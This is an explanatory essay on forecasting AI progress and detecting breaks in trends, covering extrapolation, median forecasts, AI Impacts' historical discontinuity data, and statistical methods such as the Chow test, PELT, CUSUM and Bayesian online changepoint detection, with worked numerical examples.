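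Extending the trend is still often sensible. Hong, Stein and Yu, who study financial markets, point out that simple models take less effort to use and have advantages when a forecaster must estimate their parameters. In the existential-risk tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters err when they conclude that the break rate is zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so a forecaster who starts there will attribute any number of high values to noise. Sempere argues more broadly in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that updating on evidence works only if forecasters consider the right hypothesis. Sempere suspects that in AI they often don't, citing the general failure to foresee the rise of large language models.

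Extrapolation is least reliable for tasks that AI can barely do. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right, and its reliability on each step rises steadily from year to year.

| Year | Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

After year three, a forecaster who keeps adding the latest gain of 2.2 points would predict about 7% for year five. The actual score is 35%, even though the underlying skill did not change suddenly. A forecaster who knew the reliability per step could have extrapolated that instead, but a score near zero on the whole task provides almost no information about it.

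Erdil (2025) makes a more general form of this criticism in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence, but argues that present abilities are a poor guide to progress on tasks it can't yet do. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, all of which had become prominent by 2025.

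Erdil also gives examples of forecasters who assumed that the main kind of AI in their time would last. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write explicit rules, just as systems that learn from data were making such rules less important. Economists later described AI as a cheap source of predictions, shortly before systems that generate text and images became dominant.

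The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of that work would be profitable. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but objects that a decade is long enough for AI to take on quite different tasks.

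These examples make the criticism plausible but don't test it, because Erdil chose mostly extrapolations that had failed. Choosing cases by their outcome can make extrapolation look less reliable than it is. A fair test would also count the extrapolations that succeeded and the forecasts of new abilities that never appeared.

Erdil instead reasons from the human brain, which proves that a system with limited computing power can do everything people do. On this view, AI lacks only a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take somewhere between the computation developers have already used, perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit for what evolution used, with each order of magnitude in that range equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, so the chance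 of finding the algorithm by then is up to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

This method at least gives new abilities a probability above zero. But it spreads the probability evenly because the forecaster doesn't know where the answer lies, and a different spread would give a different forecast.

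### How a median removes a warning

Groups often publish the median of their members' forecasts, the middle value when all are in order. Suppose ten people forecast next year's best score on a benchmark:

38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 43, 70, 75, 80

Seven people expect the trend to continue and three expect a jump. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, at 41.5. It would still be 41.5 if those three changed their forecasts to 44, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell that anyone expected a jump.

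The median can also hide a minority's warning when the forecasts are probabilities. If the seven forecasters each give a 5% chance to a score above 65 and the other three each give 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.5%. The mean preserves some of the warning here, but the mean of the original score forecasts is 50.8, a score that nobody expected.

The median protects a group's forecast from a few careless or extreme answers, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. In the 2025 survey, the minority that expected faster progress was right on some questions and wrong on others. The research group AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, reports how three of its staff members did in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where scores rose faster than the combined forecast. But one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified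 and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress.

A median of best guesses also leaves out each forecaster's uncertainty. The median forecast for Cybench clearly missed the result, but Epoch AI found that 70% of the 130 respondents who gave a valid 80% range had included it, even though the ranges were somewhat too narrow. Publishing the ranges or the full set of forecasts would have preserved this information. A mixture forecast, which gives separate weight to a continued trend and a break, would also have preserved it.

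A median hides minority views because of how it is calculated. Three people in one survey are too little evidence to show how often the minority is right about a coming break.

### Question wording and incentives

The forecasters' reasons on Cybench show that an apparent failure to foresee progress can have other causes. Failing to extrapolate from earlier scores was an error. The assumption that companies would withhold high scores also proved wrong, but it was relevant because the question concerned published results, and signs of dangerous hacking ability could bring a company unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI didn't test how much either reason affected the forecasts.

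The survey's starting figure probably also contributed to the low forecast. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, disclose that they gave respondents 35% as the best score so far, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, about halfway between the actual forecast and the result. This assumes that respondents added a gain to the figure they saw, which not all of them did.

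Other rules limited which results counted. A matching question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, allowed a system at most ten attempts at each task and required that the computing cost no more than paying a person to do the same work. A forecaster could therefore predict AI's abilities correctly and still get the question wrong because a high score didn't meet these rules.

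A company can also complicate questions about its safety ratings by changing the scale. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework behind four of the survey's questions. Binksmith and colleagues then expected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to end without a clear answer, but the organisers later settled it as a yes. The question on persuasion never got an answer because OpenAI had dropped the category.

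Sometimes a question's wording leads to errors only when researchers report the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panelists would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, objected that the experts had not given probabilities, and the institute corrected its report. An expert could be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panelists to say that it did.

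Incentives may also discourage warnings. Sempere argues that forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, and that some scoring systems reward people for answering many questions instead of researching a few. This could lead forecasters to rely on the current trend, because finding reasons for a break takes time. Massey and Wu suggest that, outside forecasting contests, a shop owner who profits from the old way of doing business may be slow to notice a new one. Neither Sempere nor Massey and Wu tested whether better incentives would help people foresee breaks.

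A worse forecaster can also have the better score for a long time. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. The chance of a decade without one is 82%, and after such a decade a forecaster who always said 0% will have a slightly better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%. An organisation that picks forecasters by their ten-year records would then choose the one who had ruled the catastrophe out.

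## Measuring a technological jump in years of earlier progress

A forecaster whose own data contain no breaks can still check how often other series have jumped. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers possible jumps in the history of technology, from the heights of buildings to the power of explosives. Because these are measured in different units, the group expresses the size of every jump in years, meaning how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress.

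### From a record value to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a technological jump in years of earlier progress. The researchers choose a metric, such as the longest bridge span, and collect its record values. For each new record, they decide what trend the earlier records followed and extend it to the new record's date. They then subtract the value the trend predicts from the new record and divide the difference by the earlier yearly rate of progress.

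Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 a year and stands at 100. A year later, it stands at 132. The trend would have taken it to 102, so the excess is 30, which equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate.

When a metric grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms. Suppose a metric at 100 has been growing by 10% a year and reads 440 a year later, four times the 110 that the trend implied. The size of the jump is the time that 10% growth needs to multiply a value by four:

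log 4 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 14.5 years

The two jumps are almost the same size in years, although the first value was only 29% above its trend.

The size of a jump is the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record. In an example from AI Impacts, a metric that had been rising by 2 a year was 600 five years ago and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, if a record stays unchanged for a century and then rises by exactly a century's worth of progress, there is no jump.

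Much of the procedure depends on judgement. The researchers assume a straight line or constant percentage growth unless the data clearly follow another curve. They skip a record if it has fewer than two predecessors or if earlier records are probably missing. They report jumps of at least ten years and call those of at least 100 years "large". Finally, a researcher decides whether the new value clearly departs from an established trend and, if it does, calls the jump "robust". A record can be decades ahead of the best-guess trend and still fail this test if the earlier data are too sparse or erratic to establish a trend.

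### The jumps they found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 trends, while the project's page lists 38. Twenty of the 38 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
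| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | About 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
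| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Only five of these clearly departed from an established trend, and the other 48 occurred in trends too uncertain for the jump to stand out. Some famous inventions produced no ten-year jump on the metrics examined. Penicillin, for instance, produced no such jump in US deaths from syphilis.

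The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can cause a jump. Ships had raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, and the aeroplane averaged 106. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the record until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the record at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross at its top speed, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

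The missile involved a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace calculates a minimum of about 7,000 knots for the shortest Atlantic crossing, when the fastest aeroplane in the record had reached 288. Someone who followed rocket speeds could have foreseen that the first missile to cross would break the record by a huge margin. A steady trend in one series can therefore make a jump in another predictable.

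Nuclear weapons followed less of a visible trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. To explain the jump, Grace points to a recently discovered source of energy, a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material, and spending of about $23 billion in 2018 prices.

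Jumps were most common in product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. Including less robust jumps, the 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One possible reason is that nobody had been trying to beat the earlier records. That may be true of altitude, since the Paris Gun set its record as a by-product of Germany's effort to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away.

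Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends in which growth changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the overlap may come from the method. If the metric at 100 starts rising by 32 a year instead of 2, it also reaches 132 a year later, so the calculation gives the same 15-year jump, and the change in growth rate can't be identified until the next value is available.

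### How the trend and the metric alter the size

The George Washington Bridge is in the table because the researchers assumed that earlier progress was linear. According to *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), the record span for suspension bridges rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. The new bridge added more than 500 metres, or about 130 years of progress at that rate. If we instead assume constant growth of about 1.1% a year, which also fits both records, the jump falls to 54 years and no longer counts as large. The same change reduces the jump for the 1919 flight from 351 years to about 100.

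Korzekwa notes that people at the time could not tell which kind of trend steamships were following. Later crossings by ship showed that the trend was a straight line, which makes the jump larger in hindsight than it would have looked to a forecaster who expected percentage growth. The number of years measures the size of the jump in the metric, which only sometimes matches the error a forecaster would have made.

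The estimate for the Great Eastern depends even more on how researchers extend the earlier trend. Naval ships had been growing at an increasing percentage rate. If researchers extend that curve, the ship is 11 or 13 years ahead of its time instead of about 400.

A small change in the metric can matter as much. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. Measured against the trend for the tallest structure ever built, that was a jump of roughly 10,000 years, because the trend includes millennia in which heights hardly rose. The jump was 54 years when measured against the trend for the tallest freestanding structure existing at the time. That record can fall when a spire collapses, and the researchers started a new trend for it in 1874, after which heights had risen by 2.2 metres a year.

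The telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so by Grace's estimate a ship would have delivered any message longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Similarly, nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

Sparse or missing records can also create apparent jumps. Two early cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, but AI Impacts warns that this could easily reflect ignorance of earlier machines. In book production, the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, so a data point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

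### What break rate the record supports

Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. This share probably overstates how common such jumps are among technologies in general, because the researchers were looking for them. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats any particular large jump as quite unlikely before considering what might make AI different.

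In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere used a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia entry. Twelve seemed to have had a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four, or 8% of the sample. According to a comment from the AI Impacts side, the group had investigated eight of the same technologies and found jumps in three, while Sempere had listed seven as plausibly having big ones. The two samples suggest that 32% is too high for technologies in general, but Wikipedia entries are a weak basis for a replacement figure.

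These shares are also hard to convert into a yearly break rate. In AI Impacts' trends, large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year and made up 1.4% of new data points. For a series that gets ten new data points in a decade, the yearly rate implies about a 1% chance of a jump in that decade, while the rate per data point implies about 13%. The yearly rate is low partly because many trends include long periods with hardly any data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Sempere's estimates have the same problem. Among technologies with a big jump, the average time from first mention to first big jump was 1,055 years, but it fell to 88 years when Sempere left out printing and started counting no earlier than 1750.

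Both rates leave out smaller jumps, changes in scatter, and changes in growth rate that never put the metric a century ahead. Measuring in years also makes jumps look small where progress is fast. A metric that doubles every year would have to reach about 1,000 times its trend to show a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or when the neural network AlexNet reduced errors in image recognition in 2012. A much smaller jump could still make a forecast for the following year badly wrong.

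### Comparing a deviation with past forecast errors

Measuring a deviation in years also doesn't show whether ordinary scatter could have produced it. To address this, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how far trend forecasts would have missed in the past. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. For each possible starting year, they forecast later costs using only the five most recent yearly changes. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

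Their basic model works with the logarithm of cost. It assumes a constant average rate of change plus a random shock each year, and the effect of each shock is permanent. The typical size of a forecast error is then roughly

K × √(t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, t is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets grows because shocks accumulate. The second reflects the error in the estimated trend, which costs the forecaster more the further she extends it. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.1 K after one year and 5.5 K after ten.

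Dividing each actual error by its typical size puts all the technologies on a common scale. If the model is right, the results should follow a Student t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails than a normal distribution because K is estimated from few data points. The basic model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. The model fit well once Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next.

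Two of their series show why scatter matters. The costs of US milk and of aluminium both fell by about 2% a year, so a cost 10% below trend after one year would represent about five years of progress in either case. Milk's yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 2%, so this deviation would be five times the typical error and would almost never occur by chance. For aluminium the standard deviation was about 8%, so a deviation at least this far below trend should occur by chance about one year in ten.

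The same method gives probabilities for distant years. The price of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The 53 series contain several clear breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks separately, but the forecast errors include the breaks' effects, and the trends were still useful for forecasting. A deviation far outside the usual errors is therefore a good candidate for a break.

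Selection affects these results too, probably in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop, so her errors could well have been larger.

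## Finding a break in a series of measurements

A value far outside a trend's usual errors may indicate a break. To test this, an analyst has to compare explanations of the whole series with and without a break. The first four procedures below are for analyzing a complete series, and the last two are for deciding as each value arrives.

| Procedure | What the analyst supplies | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
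| Chow test | One suspected date | A test of whether two trends fit better than one |
| Sup-F scan | A range of possible dates | The best-fitting date and a test of the break |
| PELT | A penalty for each break | The number of breaks and their dates |
| Hidden Markov model | The number of regimes | The probability of each regime at each time |
| CUSUM | An expected mean, an allowance and a threshold | An alarm |
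| Bayesian online detection | A break rate | Probabilities for the time since the last break |

### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the simplest of these tests in 1960. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, which gives S. She then fits separate lines to the values before and after the suspected date, which gives S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

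F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of values and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two (a level and a slope).

To imitate noise, we can move most values in the invented series, whose growth rate changes after year four, up or down by 1. The series becomes 11, 11, 14, 17, 20, 27, 30, 37. A single line fitted to these values has a total squared error of 33.15. Separate lines for years one to four and five to eight have total squared errors of 2.70 and 3.20, or 5.90 combined.

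F = [(33.15 − 5.90) ÷ 2] ÷ [5.90 ÷ 4] ≈ 9.2

If there were no break, and the errors were independent and normally distributed with constant scatter, F would exceed 6.9 only 5% of the time. The analyst can therefore reject the single line if she chose the date without looking at the data, for instance because a new law took effect that year.

Even then, a high F only shows that two lines fit better than one, which could also happen if the data followed a smooth curve. The test can also miss a change in scatter, because it compares the lines and not the spread of the data around them.

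### Searching for the date

Analysts often don't know the date of a break in advance, but they can calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest value, called the sup-F (for supremum). In the example, with at least three values on each side of the break, F is 8.5 for a break after year three, 9.2 after year four and 8.6 after year five. The largest value is at the correct year, but by a small margin.

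Searching several dates also makes a high F more likely by chance, because noise can look like a break at any of them. The largest F therefore needs a higher threshold than an F for a single date. A cautious correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among the three dates, which raises the threshold from 6.9 to 13.5. The largest F in this series is below the new threshold, so the test misses a real break. The correction is somewhat too strict because neighbouring dates share most of their data.

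A bootstrap finds a better threshold by simulation. The analyst fits a single line to the data, then adds randomly drawn errors from that fit back to the line to create an artificial series without a break. She runs the whole scan on this series, records the largest F, and repeats the process thousands of times with new draws. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as that of the real series.

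*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this method on a test of how well AI models design experiments. It looked for a break at each release date that left at least three models on either side, and created 3,000 artificial series. On a measure of how efficiently the models used computing power, the largest F was 26.5, with a p-value below 0.001. On a measure of the final results alone, the largest F was 7.2, with a p-value of 0.12, so the paper kept a single trend for that measure.

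For that second measure, with the 17 models in the scan, a standard F table gives an F of 7.2 a p-value of about 0.008. That assumes the date was fixed in advance. Multiplying by the dozen or so dates searched gives roughly 0.1, close to the bootstrap's figure. An analyst who ran the scan but used the standard table would have reported a break on very weak evidence.

The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break on the efficiency measure fell on the same date in 48% of the samples, and in another 20% it fell on the release date of a later model.

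### Looking for several breaks

A scan of this kind looks for one break. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, can find any number. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, designed it to find the division of a series that minimises

total cost = sum of the segments' costs + β × number of breaks

A segment's error measures how badly a simple model fits it, for example by the squared distances of its values from their mean. Without the penalty β, the best division would put nearly every value in its own segment.

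The algorithm works through the series one value at a time. At each value, it tries each remaining earlier position as the last break. For each position, it adds the misfit of the final segment and the penalty to the lowest total already found for the data before that position. It stores the best result and drops positions that can never again be the best last break, which saves time without changing the answer. After the final value, it traces back through the stored results to list the breaks.

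Suppose the readings are 10, 11, 14 and 15. As one segment, they have a mean of 12.5 and a cost of 17. A break in the middle leaves two segments that cost 0.5 each, which saves 16. The result then depends on the penalty:

| Penalty per break | Breaks found |
|---|---|
| Above 16 | None |
| Between 0.5 and 16 | One, after the second reading |
| Below 0.5 | Three, one after each reading except the last |

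The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to set the penalty β. It is a rule for comparing models that adds a penalty for each number a model estimates. It sets β to p × ln(n), where p is the number of extra quantities that each break adds and n is the number of measurements. Here a break adds a new mean and a date, so β is 2 × ln(4), or about 2.8. The squared errors must first be divided by the variance of the ordinary scatter. If the standard deviation of that scatter is 1, the break reduces the total by 16, well above β, so the break is kept. If the standard deviation is 3, the reduction is only 1.8, so the best answer is no break.

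PELT is exact, unlike the older method of binary segmentation, which finds one break, splits the series there and searches each part again. An early mistake can therefore cause errors in later splits. Killick and colleagues found that PELT was substantially more accurate in simulations. Binary segmentation was faster, but speed hardly matters for a series with a few dozen AI models.

An exact method still gives a bad answer if its measure of error doesn't suit the data. Many analysts use PELT to look for changes in the mean. On the steady series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, the total squared error is 168 with one mean and 40 with two, so the method will report a break in the middle of an unbroken trend. For growing data, it is better to fit a line to each segment.

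### Allowing a return to an earlier regime

Suppose a series reads 10, 11, 9, 20, 21, 19, 10, 9, 11. PELT would find three segments and estimate a separate mean for each. It would not identify the last segment as a return to the level of the first.

A hidden Markov model assumes that a series moves among a fixed number of regimes, which the analyst cannot observe directly. Here she would specify two. The procedure starts by guessing each regime's mean and scatter, and the chance of moving from one regime to the other. It calculates how likely each value is to belong to each regime, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The fitted model places the series in a low regime, then a high one, then the low one again. Because it treats both low periods as the same regime, it estimates the low mean from six values instead of three.

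A regime-switching model suits series that alternate between calm and crisis. A forecaster can also use it to estimate how likely the present regime is to end. But the data may contain too few switches to estimate this well, and a model with too many regimes will fit noise.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a six-regime model to monthly counts of self-driving incidents, which were zero in 57% of months and never higher than four. The model assumed that values in each regime follow a bell curve, but with so few incidents, the curves narrowed to single whole numbers. A regime that means "exactly two incidents" isn't useful for estimating the underlying risk. The researchers kept six regimes to match the six phases in their theory, and acknowledge that a model designed for counts would be more appropriate.

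### Raising an alarm as data arrive

An analyst who watches a live series can't wait for several years of data after each possible break. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, lets small deviations add up until they justify an alarm. It needs an expected mean, an allowance for deviations too small to matter, and an alarm threshold. After each reading, the analyst updates a running sum:

new sum = old sum + reading − expected mean − allowance

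If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero, so that low values during a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. Suppose the expected mean is 10, the allowance is 1 and the threshold is 5.

| Reading | Reading − 10 − 1 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 7 |

The sum passes 5 at the fourth reading, which triggers the alarm. If the jump came at the third reading, the detection delay is one reading. This version detects only rises, but a second sum with the signs reversed would detect falls.

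With a lower threshold, the alarm would have come sooner, but noise would also have triggered it more often. To calculate this trade-off exactly in a simple case, suppose that ordinary readings are equally likely to be 8 or 12, and that after a jump of 3 they are equally likely to be 11 or 15. The sum starts at zero in both columns.

| Alarm threshold | Average readings until a false alarm | Average readings needed to detect the jump |
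|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 116 | 4 |
| 8 | 766 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 8 triples the time needed to detect the jump, but makes false alarms about 55 times rarer. The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a late detection would do, and on how often new readings arrive. Waiting for four readings may be acceptable if they arrive monthly but far too long if they arrive yearly.

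Smaller jumps take longer to find. With a threshold of 5, a jump of 1 takes 12 readings on average. CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the expected mean. If the true mean was 11 all along and the analyst set it at 10, she would get a false alarm about every 12 readings instead of every 116. For a series with a trend, she should apply CUSUM to the differences between the readings and her forecasts, or ordinary growth will trigger the alarm.

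Some researchers use the name CUSUM for a method that looks back over a complete series. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses such a method to find when a small language model began to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones during training. The method compares the average before each possible training step with the average after it and picks the step with the largest difference. For sentences with one type of verb, it put the change at step 30,000, while a second method put it at step 8,200. For one type of question, the first method put the change at step 350 and the second at step 9,750.

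The second method looked for broader changes in the data, so some disagreement was likely. But a simple difference between two averages is also least reliable near the ends of a series, where one average is calculated from few values. The two break points it gave here, steps 30,000 and 350, are both near an end of the 30,800-step training run.

### Updating the probability of a break

An alarm either sounds or doesn't. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that instead gives a probability for each possible "run length", the time since the last break. The analyst supplies a break rate and a model of how values behave within a regime. As each value arrives, the method does the following:

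1. For every possible run length, it calculates how well the data since that break would have predicted the new value.
2. It divides the probability between a continued run and a new break, according to the break rate.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In outline, the probability of a break comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose four values follow a trend that implies 18 next, the break rate is 5% a year, and the new value is 28. The probability of a value near 28 is, say, 0.1% if the old trend continues and 2% if there has been a break, after which the level could be almost anything. The weight for no break is 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, and the weight for a break is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The probability of a break is therefore 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00095), or about 51%.

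If the assumed break rate were 1%, the same value of 28 would give a break probability of only 17%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) explains that a higher rate makes the method more sensitive, which shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) warns that badly chosen settings can make both the estimated run lengths and the forecasts inaccurate.

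Adams and MacKay applied the method to British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962, and assumed an average of 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, between breaks. Someone with less historical data could run the method with several assumed break rates and report how the answer changes.

The method also produces a forecast that allows for a break, by weighting the predictions from every possible run length. This can be more useful than an alarm when the evidence is still unclear. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that the updating is essentially the same as in a hidden Markov model. However, the basic version of the method treats each regime as new, even when the series has returned to an earlier one.

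### No break, one break or a smooth curve

When growth speeds up gradually, a single straight line will often fit it poorly. An analyst who fits only straight lines will then find a break, because two lines fit a curve better than one does. The analyst should therefore also test a smooth curve as a possible explanation.

BIC gives each explanation a score that combines its fit with a charge for complexity:

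BIC = n × ln(squared errors ÷ n) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of quantities the analyst must estimate for an explanation, and lower scores are better. The date of a break should count as one of these quantities if the analyst searched for it. The table compares three explanations of the series 11, 11, 14, 17, 20, 27, 30, 37. The smooth curve is a quadratic, whose slope changes by the same amount each year.

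| Explanation | Squared errors | Quantities estimated | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 33.2 | 2 | 15.5 |
| Two lines, break after year four | 5.9 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Smooth curve | 4.8 | 3 | 2.2 |

Two lines have a better BIC score than one, but the curve scores better than both. This ranking is wrong, because the series was built with a sudden change in growth rate and a little added noise. Eight noisy values aren't enough to distinguish a sudden change from a smooth curve. Forcing the lines to meet leaves one fewer quantity to estimate, but the score is still worse than the curve's.

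The curve implies about 52 in year ten, while the second line implies about 47. With a typical error of about 1 in each reading, two more years of data could well show which fits better. Until then, it is fair to conclude that growth has sped up, but the data don't show whether it did so suddenly.

A bootstrap can test the break against the curve. The analyst fits the curve, creates artificial series by adding its errors back to it, and fits both the curve and two lines to each series. If the two lines outperform the curve by at least as much as in the real data in, say, 30% of the artificial series, their better fit to the real data is weak evidence of a break. Generating the artificial series from a straight line would instead test whether growth changed at all.

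BIC is only approximate with so few values, so a difference of one or two points is too small to justify choosing one explanation over another. A larger difference can only show which of the listed explanations is best, and the correct one may not be on the list.

### Common errors

Many series are too short to test reliably for a break. Fitting two separate lines takes four coefficients, so eight values leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. A scan should require at least three values on each side, because a line fits any two points perfectly, but three is still very few. If a scan of a short series finds no break, the series may have been too short to detect one.

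Breaks near the end of the data are especially hard to establish, although people usually want to know about them most. Suppose a series of 20 values has no trend and jumps to a new level. If only two values follow the jump, it has to be about 1.7 times as large to stand out as clearly as one with ten values on each side. The newest values may also be revised later. A useful check is to repeat the analysis without them. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped the two newest models, the share of their bootstrap samples with a significant break fell to 82%. It stayed at 91% or more in every other check.

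Most standard tests assume independent errors. In real series, a high value often follows another high value, perhaps because the same temporary cause affects both. A few such values in a row can look like a new regime. If errors one month apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional month, 24 monthly values provide about as much information about their average as eight independent ones. A test that treats all 24 as independent will produce too many false alarms.

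An ordinary bootstrap has the same weakness, because drawing errors one at a time destroys their correlation. A block bootstrap preserves some of that correlation by drawing several neighbouring errors together. The blocks need to be long enough to span the period over which errors are correlated, so a short series contains few of them.

An analyst can make the last error in good faith. Knowing that something important happened in 2022, she tries several penalties until PELT puts a break there, then presents the break as evidence that the event mattered. But she used the event to choose the penalty, so the match can't confirm the event's effect. Abraham and colleagues list "event alignment" as the criterion for the PELT penalty in their self-driving data. Major crises appeared at every penalty they tried, which makes those breaks more credible, but a match at the chosen penalty alone would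 be weak evidence.

Their deepfake analysis had a related problem. Before looking for breaks, they removed the effects of media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. The setting that best fitted the data left a series they considered too smooth for break detection, so they chose another. That choice could have produced the break, but they report that the main result holds across a range of settings, including the best-fitting one.

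It is better to fix the penalty before looking at known events, or to report the results for a range of penalties. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that computes the results for a range efficiently. A break that appears across a wide range of reasonable penalties deserves more confidence than one that appears at a single value.

### Placebo dates

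A known event can look important because nobody checked other dates. A placebo test repeats the same analysis at dates when nothing relevant is known to have happened. If the event caused an unusually clear break, the break found at its date should be clearer than those found at the placebo dates.

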